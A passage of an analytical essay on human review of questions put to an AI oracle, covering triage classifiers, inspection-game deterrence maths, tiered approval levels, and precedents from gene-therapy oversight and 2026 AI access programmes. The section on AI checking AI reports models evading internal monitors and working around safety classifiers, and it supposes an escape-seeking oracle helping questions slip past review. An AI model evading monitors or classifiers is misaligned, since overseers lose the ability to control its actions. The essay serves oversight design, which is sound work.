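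Lijo uses the same statistics to work out when someone can safely stop checking. In Lijo's model, checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate is lower than the cost of finding an error divided by the cost of missing one. If finding a dangerous question takes a committee-hour worth $1,000, and missing one causes $1 billion of harm, the rate has to be below one in a million. Showing that it is would take about three million checks that find no dangerous questions.

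None of this helps much when one answer can do irreversible harm. A 5% sample stops at most one such question in 20 if reviewers take it before the oracle answers, and none if they take it afterwards. Nobody can recall a dangerous answer the way the FBI can recall a report.

### When askers respond to the checks

People may ask fewer dangerous questions if they expect to be caught, though this section has so far assumed that the number doesn't depend on how many questions reviewers check. Inspection games, which mathematicians developed to study problems such as arms control, describe how inspectors and the people they inspect respond to each other.

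Suppose an asker gains G from a dangerous answer if nobody examines the question, and suffers a penalty P if somebody does. If reviewers examine a share s of questions, misuse stops paying when

s ≥ G / (G + P)

A 5% sample is enough if the penalty is at least 19 times the gain. Reviewers have to examine half the questions if the penalty only equals the gain, and two-thirds if it is half the gain.

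The penalty may be large for a researcher who would lose a career, but it may mean nothing to a foreign weapons programme or to someone who needs only one answer and does not care about losing access. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the share of questions that reviewers must examine approaches 100%, so deterring these askers would require reviewing every question, which sampling was meant to avoid.

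The committee's incentives cause a further problem. Suppose each check takes resources worth R and stopping a dangerous question prevents harm H. A committee that decides day by day whether checking is worthwhile will check only if the fraction of dangerous questions exceeds R/H. If it checks enough to deter everyone, it finds nothing, so the checks begin to look wasteful and it cuts back until misuse is worth attempting again.

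In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, reviewers examine a share G/(G + P) of questions, and a share R/H of questions are dangerous. A harsher penalty P therefore reduces checking but leaves misuse unchanged, because R/H does not depend on P.

The committee can avoid this by committing to check a fixed share of questions, slightly above G/(G + P), and keeping to it even in years when it finds little misuse. Anyone who misuses the AI would then lose more than they gain on average. A harsher penalty helps because it lowers the share the committee has to check. Software should choose the questions, so that busy members cannot quietly skip some.

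Such a commitment matters even more if reviewers bear little of the harm themselves. If a check costs $1,000 and a dangerous question causes $1 billion in harm, a committee that counted the whole loss would tolerate one dangerous question in a million. If its members considered only the reprimand they might receive, and thought it as bad as losing $20,000, they would tolerate one in 20.

A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous questions in a test may catch fewer once people who mean harm learn what it flags. If its catch rate fell to 60%, it would miss 40 dangerous questions a day instead of five. Checking a random sample of unflagged questions gives every question some chance of being reviewed.

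### How partial review measures up

Triage can give reviewers much of what they need for meaningful oversight. The organisation can give them enough time for each flagged question, send questions about viruses to a virologist, and let them reject a question before the oracle answers it. Reviewers can also see who is asking if the system passes that information on.

The catch rate is harder to achieve, because the system stops a dangerous question only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer then rejects it. Almost all flagged questions are still harmless, and in the image searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one. If reviewers did the same, they would approve about 28 of the 95 dangerous questions that reached them, many more than the five the classifier missed. The system would then stop about two-thirds of the day's dangerous questions.

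Stopping two-thirds of the dangerous questions could be well worth the effort for a risk such as fraud, where the harm from many small cases adds up. But the AI would still answer more than 30 of them every day, which is far too many if any one could cause a catastrophe.

In a small closed project, triage might catch more dangerous questions than reviewing everything. The five-person committee can give each of its 1,500 questions a year an hour. Suppose it recognises 80% of the dangerous ones that way. If a cautious classifier flagged 300 questions, including 99% of the dangerous ones, the committee would have five hours for each. It would then stop more dangerous questions as long as the extra time raised its recognition rate above 81%, which the project could test with planted questions.

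Random sampling cannot pass the same test by itself. Even perfect reviewers would catch, at most, the same share of isolated dangerous questions as the share of all questions they examine. If they review questions only after the oracle has answered, they also lose the authority to block an answer. The fourth premise of the argument from impracticality, that reviewing only some questions is not real oversight, therefore holds for sampling when a single answer can cause a catastrophe. Whether it holds for triage depends on how many dangerous questions the classifier and reviewers miss between them.

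### Trusting one AI to check another

People want to review questions to an oracle partly because they do not fully trust powerful AI. Critics can object that triage just makes people trust a different AI instead, the one that chooses which questions they review.

The objection has some force for the systems now in use. In Cunningham and colleagues' work, the classifier that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 is itself a version of Claude, and the probe measures Sonnet's internal activity. If related models share a blind spot, both safeguards could miss the same question.

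Newer models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than the company's previous model and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to. Anthropic found rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers during use inside the company, apparently to finish a user's task. Neither finding is about AIs sorting people's questions, but an oracle that wanted to escape would have a reason to help certain questions get past review.

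**Simpler classifiers** reduce the risk that the sorter has aims of its own. A probe multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, so it cannot plan. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small language model needs about 8 billion. Lijo talked the AI reviewer out of checking by telling it that errors were rare, which no one could do to a probe.

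But a probe relies on the internal activity of the model it monitors, so an oracle that could control that activity might mislead the probe. A simple classifier that uses only the text of the question avoids this dependence, though it may be less accurate. Using both would help if they make different mistakes. If each misses 5% of dangerous questions, only 0.25% get past both when the misses are independent, but 5% do when both miss the same questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier agreed less closely than two ordinary classifiers did, and that combining them worked better than using either alone.

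**Random checks of unflagged questions** let people test the classifier without relying on another AI. They can reveal common problems but will probably miss rare ones. If a million questions included 100 dangerous ones and the classifier missed them all, 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of finding one. Planting dangerous questions as tests would expose the failure almost at once.

Reviewers can find more of the missed dangerous questions by checking those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose four of the five dangerous questions missed each day are among the 10,000 unflagged questions with the highest scores. If 28 reviewers checked a total of 1,000 of those each day, they would find a missed dangerous question about every two and a half days. The same number of checks spread over all the unflagged questions would find one about every 200 days. Reviewers should still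 spread some checks evenly, because the scores come from the AI being tested.

**Mandatory review of named subjects** would have people examine every question on certain subjects, such as dangerous viruses, even if the classifier gave it a low score. Software would still have to recognise the subject, but that is usually easier than judging whether someone means harm. People can also read and criticise a list of subjects. If 2% of the million daily questions were about listed subjects, reviewing them would take about 560 people.

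A list works only when the danger is visible in the question. The radio engineer who asks for the nearest point on a grid does not mention encryption, so a list that includes encryption could easily miss the question.

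## Different levels of approval for different questions and users

In a tiered system, the level of approval required depends on the type of question or user. The simplest triage only determines whether a person reviews a question at all. With tiers, a single reviewer can handle a moderately risky question in an hour, which leaves the full committee more time for the few questions that could lead to a disaster.

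### A scheme with three levels

A project could base a question's level of approval on five factors: its subject, the harm an answer might do, whether people could undo that harm, whether they could check the answer before acting on it, and who is asking. The most worrying factor should determine the level. If the project averaged the factors, a request for a method of making poison might be assigned a middle level because a chemist could easily check the answer.

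The asker's identity should carry less weight than the other factors. A good record might move a question from level 2 to level 1, but never out of level 3, because even a trusted user could pass on a dangerous answer or have their account stolen.

Suppose the five-person committee, which has 150 reviewer-hours a week, receives 100 questions a week and divides them like this:

| Level | Who approves | Reviewer time | Questions a week | Hours a week |
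|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody in advance, but a reviewer reads one in ten afterwards | 15 minutes for each one read | 70 | 2 |
| 2 | One reviewer who knows the field | 1 hour | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | All five members, who examine the question and then the answer | 3 hours each | 5 | 75 |

If someone also spends five minutes assigning each question to a level, the total is about 110 reviewer-hours. Giving all 100 questions an hour with the full committee would take 500. With levels, the most dangerous questions get 15 reviewer-hours each instead of five.

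Level 3 questions take up most of the review time. Only three more a week would add 45 hours and push the committee past its limit.

### Four questions and their levels

| Question | Worst plausible harm | Can people undo it? | Can they check the answer first? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer: which bulldozer blade moves the most earth per litre of fuel? | A poor product | Yes | Yes, with a prototype | 1 |
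| A finance ministry: how much would a higher fuel tax raise next year? | Insider dealing, a bad budget | Partly | Only against past data | 2 |
| A vaccine laboratory: which mutations would help this virus spread between people? | A pandemic | No | Only through dangerous experiments | 3 |
| A new government: how should we reorganise the whole economy? | Mass unemployment or hunger | Hardly | No | 3 |

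The bulldozer question stays at level 1 only while engineers can test everything in the answer. If the oracle also supplied control software that they could not inspect, the question would belong at level 2.

Much of the danger with the tax forecast is that some people could learn the answer before others. An official could trade on it, and drivers who heard of it might fill their tanks before the tax rose, which would make the forecast wrong. A reviewer could approve the question on condition that the ministry publishes the answer at a fixed time. The ministry could also ask about several tax rates, so the question does not reveal which one it is planning.

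The vaccine laboratory may well have an honest purpose, but that isn't enough to approve its question. Anthropic points out that making live vaccines requires growing the pathogen they protect against, and that people who mean harm can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. The committee could offer the laboratory a narrower question, such as which of twelve outbreak samples to test first. The answer would help the laboratory without explaining how to make the virus more dangerous.

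A list of dangerous subjects would miss the request for an economic plan, because economics would be unlikely to appear on it. The request reaches level 3 because a mistake would affect a whole country and nobody can test the plan beforehand. The answer might contain thousands of linked measures, far too many for five people to check in a few hours. It would also give a manipulative oracle many opportunities to influence people. The committee should probably refuse the request as worded and ask for narrower questions, such as which ports lose the most time to customs checks.

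### Levels in research ethics

American ethics boards have long sorted studies into three levels. Exempt studies, such as most anonymous surveys, need no review by the board, though someone usually confirms that the exemption applies. Studies that carry minimal risk and fit a published list get expedited review, in which the board's chair or one experienced member can approve them alone. Other studies go to a meeting of the full board, which must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist.

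Under the federal rules, an expedited reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one. This protects researchers from one person's mistaken refusal, but it would work badly for an oracle committee. A reviewer who doubted a level 2 question would have to take up 15 hours of the committee's time, while approving it would take none, so a considerate reviewer would lean towards approval. It would be safer to let one reviewer refuse a question and let the asker appeal.

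A lower level of review is not always faster. Before the pandemic, expedited reviews at the Kyrgyz ethics committee typically took longer than regular ones. Data from the United States are too scarce to show how much time having different levels saves.

### The committee that stopped reviewing gene therapy trials

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, dates from the 1970s. It later began reviewing gene-transfer trials one by one. In these trials, doctors put new genetic material into patients. Brown's *Zooming Through Review* describes a panel of 14 scientists and nine public representatives, and reports that the NIH started to withdraw from routine review in the 1990s under its director Harold Varmus.

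In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The committee had discussed the trial individually a few years earlier, but this did not prevent his death. Investigations then found that researchers across the field had not reported hundreds of serious medical problems to the NIH on time, and the agency tightened its rules again.

By 2014, according to the National Academies, a gene-transfer trial had to go through the NIH committee, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a local ethics board and a local biosafety committee. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recommended that the NIH committee review individual trials only in exceptional cases, while the NIH continued to register all of them.

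The NIH director accepted this, citing progress in the field and the delays caused by duplicate review. One sign of an exceptional case was a possible toxic effect so little known that other reviewers might struggle to assess it.

In 2019, the agency ended the exceptional reviews as well. The NIH (2019) also dropped the requirement to submit trial plans and reports to it, renamed the committee, and gave it the broader task of advising on emerging biotechnologies. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) describes the committee's authority as "waxing and waning" over the decades.

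The 2014 change seems to reflect what reviewers had learned. They had decades of experience with such trials, three other bodies still examined each one, and the committee could still step in when something was new. The 2019 change is harder to judge. Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher quoted by Young, agreed that it was time to stop reviewing every trial but valued the committee as a public forum for new safety concerns. Young also reports that the agency's database of trials was to go offline that year. Regulators still received safety reports, so losing the database mainly affected outsiders, who could no longer use it to judge whether ending the reviews had been a mistake.

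An oracle committee has less room to cut back its reviews in this way, because it may be the only body that examines a question. If it stopped reviewing a class of questions, it should at least keep a full record of them and the power to resume review.

### Access programmes in 2026

AI developers already use tiers of access, mostly by user. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for weaknesses in software, but if they ask for a way to exploit one, a weaker model answers. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions on such work.

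Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security specialists:

| Level | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | Maximum users | Target time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the planned work and basic security controls | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations that test security by attacking systems | Also stricter controls, staff background checks and proof of expertise | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
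| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | Also why the Red Team level is not enough, in a joint review with the US government | 25 | None |

Applicants who ask for a higher level can use a lower one they qualify for while they wait. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, has people review automated safety flags, and can narrow or withdraw access. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs separate approval. Under the usual arrangement, its staff must review the results before a client sees them, and the client never puts questions to the model.

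OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to a limited set of organisations in the company's Daybreak security programme, with wider access due within days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by the model.

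To decide who gets Daybreak access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check of the business followed by an internal review, but gives no target time. After approval, an administrator still has to turn on the looser safeguards, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch them on before making a request. The FBI's change to an opt-in default worked similarly.

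After release, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and monitors more of their activity. OpenAI also uses a monitor to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. If that monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues.

Approved users could pass their access on to others, which OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to do. In October, it set a similar condition for its models in general. From 20 November, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require services that give other people direct access to its models to get approval first. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must maintain protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. An ordinary app that uses a model for its own features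 does not need this approval.

All these programmes approve users or services, and the users then ask freely within the rules. If each of the 75 people on a Red Team account asked 20 questions every working day, one approval would cover about 375,000 questions a year.

### Standing approvals and emergencies

A standing approval is a middle option between approving each question and approving a user. It lets named people ask a specified line of questions for a limited time. OpenAI's programme for biologists is close to this, because it restricts each customer to the research activities described in the customer's approved application.

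An oracle committee might let the vaccine laboratory ask up to 200 questions about storage and dosage over the next 90 days, but none about how the virus spreads. At 95% utilisation, this would cut the 40-question inquiry from about 27 weeks to just over three working days of waiting, plus the time for one careful review.

In return, nobody would see the exact questions in advance. The software would have to enforce the limits, and the laboratory would need to go back to the committee if an answer took the research in an unexpected direction.

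Expiry dates matter because staff leave and projects change. If the committee has 100 standing approvals and each renewal takes an hour, renewing them every 180 days takes about four hours a week, while renewing them every 30 days takes about 23.

An approval should also lapse when the oracle becomes more capable. OpenAI has done something similar with Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two levels. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol they get the standard safeguards unless they also have approval for the higher level.

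American medicine has a useful precedent for emergencies. A doctor can use an experimental drug without the ethics board's prior approval if a patient's life is in danger, no standard treatment will do, and there is no time to consult the board. The doctor must report this within five working days. The board must review any further use, so the exception covers one patient and does not become routine.

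An oracle project could let a duty reviewer approve an urgent question alone and have the full committee examine the decision within a few days. The later review could expose false claims of urgency and improve the next decision, but it could not take back the answer. This arrangement is acceptable for a flood forecast, but at least two people should approve a level 3 question beforehand, however urgent it is.

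The emergency route takes more reviewer time than the normal one. If the duty reviewer spends an hour on a level 2 question and each of the five members later spends an hour on the decision, the question takes six reviewer-hours instead of one. Keeping one person at a desk day and night would take 168 hours a week, more than the committee's total capacity, so members would have to take turns being on call at home.

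### How tiers fail

Level 1 questions get no review before the oracle answers them, so askers have a reason to describe their questions as harmless. A level 3 question labelled as level 1 would skip review, much as mislabelled FBI searches bypassed the lawyers. An oracle project should have someone other than the asker assign the level. A second person could then check every level 1 label without seeing the first person's reasons, and either of them could raise the level. For 70 questions a week, at five minutes each, this takes about six hours.

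A user can also split a large task into small questions. If the committee rejects a plan for the whole economy, the government could ask 200 questions about ports, pensions and prices. Each question might qualify for level 1 or 2 approval, but together the answers could amount to the plan the committee rejected.

One remedy is for a reviewer to read everything each user has asked in the past month and send all of it to level 3 if the questions add up to something dangerous. With 50 users and an hour per user each month, this takes about 12 hours a week. It fails if one person can pose as many users. Anthropic reports that people who try to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, so a project would need to verify its users' identities. Even then, two real users could divide a dangerous task between them.

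Pressure to move classes of question to a lower level is harder to resist, because each move can look reasonable. Moving a class with three questions a week from level 3 to level 2 would free 42 hours. If the committee moved a tenth of its remaining level 3 classes down every year, fewer than half would be left after seven years.

An approval requirement can disappear quickly. Until October 2022, developers who built applications on OpenAI's models had to wait for the company to approve them. OpenAI dropped the wait that month, and about two weeks later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead. The October 2026 rule restored prior approval, but only for services that pass on direct access to the models.

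Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards more gradually. It started with a very broad filter because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. While people used the model for other work, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter.

A committee could require a trial before it moves a class of questions to a lower level of approval. One reviewer would decide each question alone, and the full committee would decide it without knowing the reviewer's verdict. At three questions a week, this would add three hours of work a week. If the two verdicts agreed on 59 questions in a row, which would take about 20 weeks, the committee could be 95% confident that they agree at least 95% of the time. But agreement on harmless questions proves little, so the trial would have to include planted dangerous ones. The class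 should also return to its old level after a year unless the committee renews the change.

These three precautions add about 21 hours to the original 110, which raises utilisation from 73% to 87%. If the committee behaved like the single queue in the earlier examples, the average wait would grow to about two and a half times as long, even without any renewals or emergencies.
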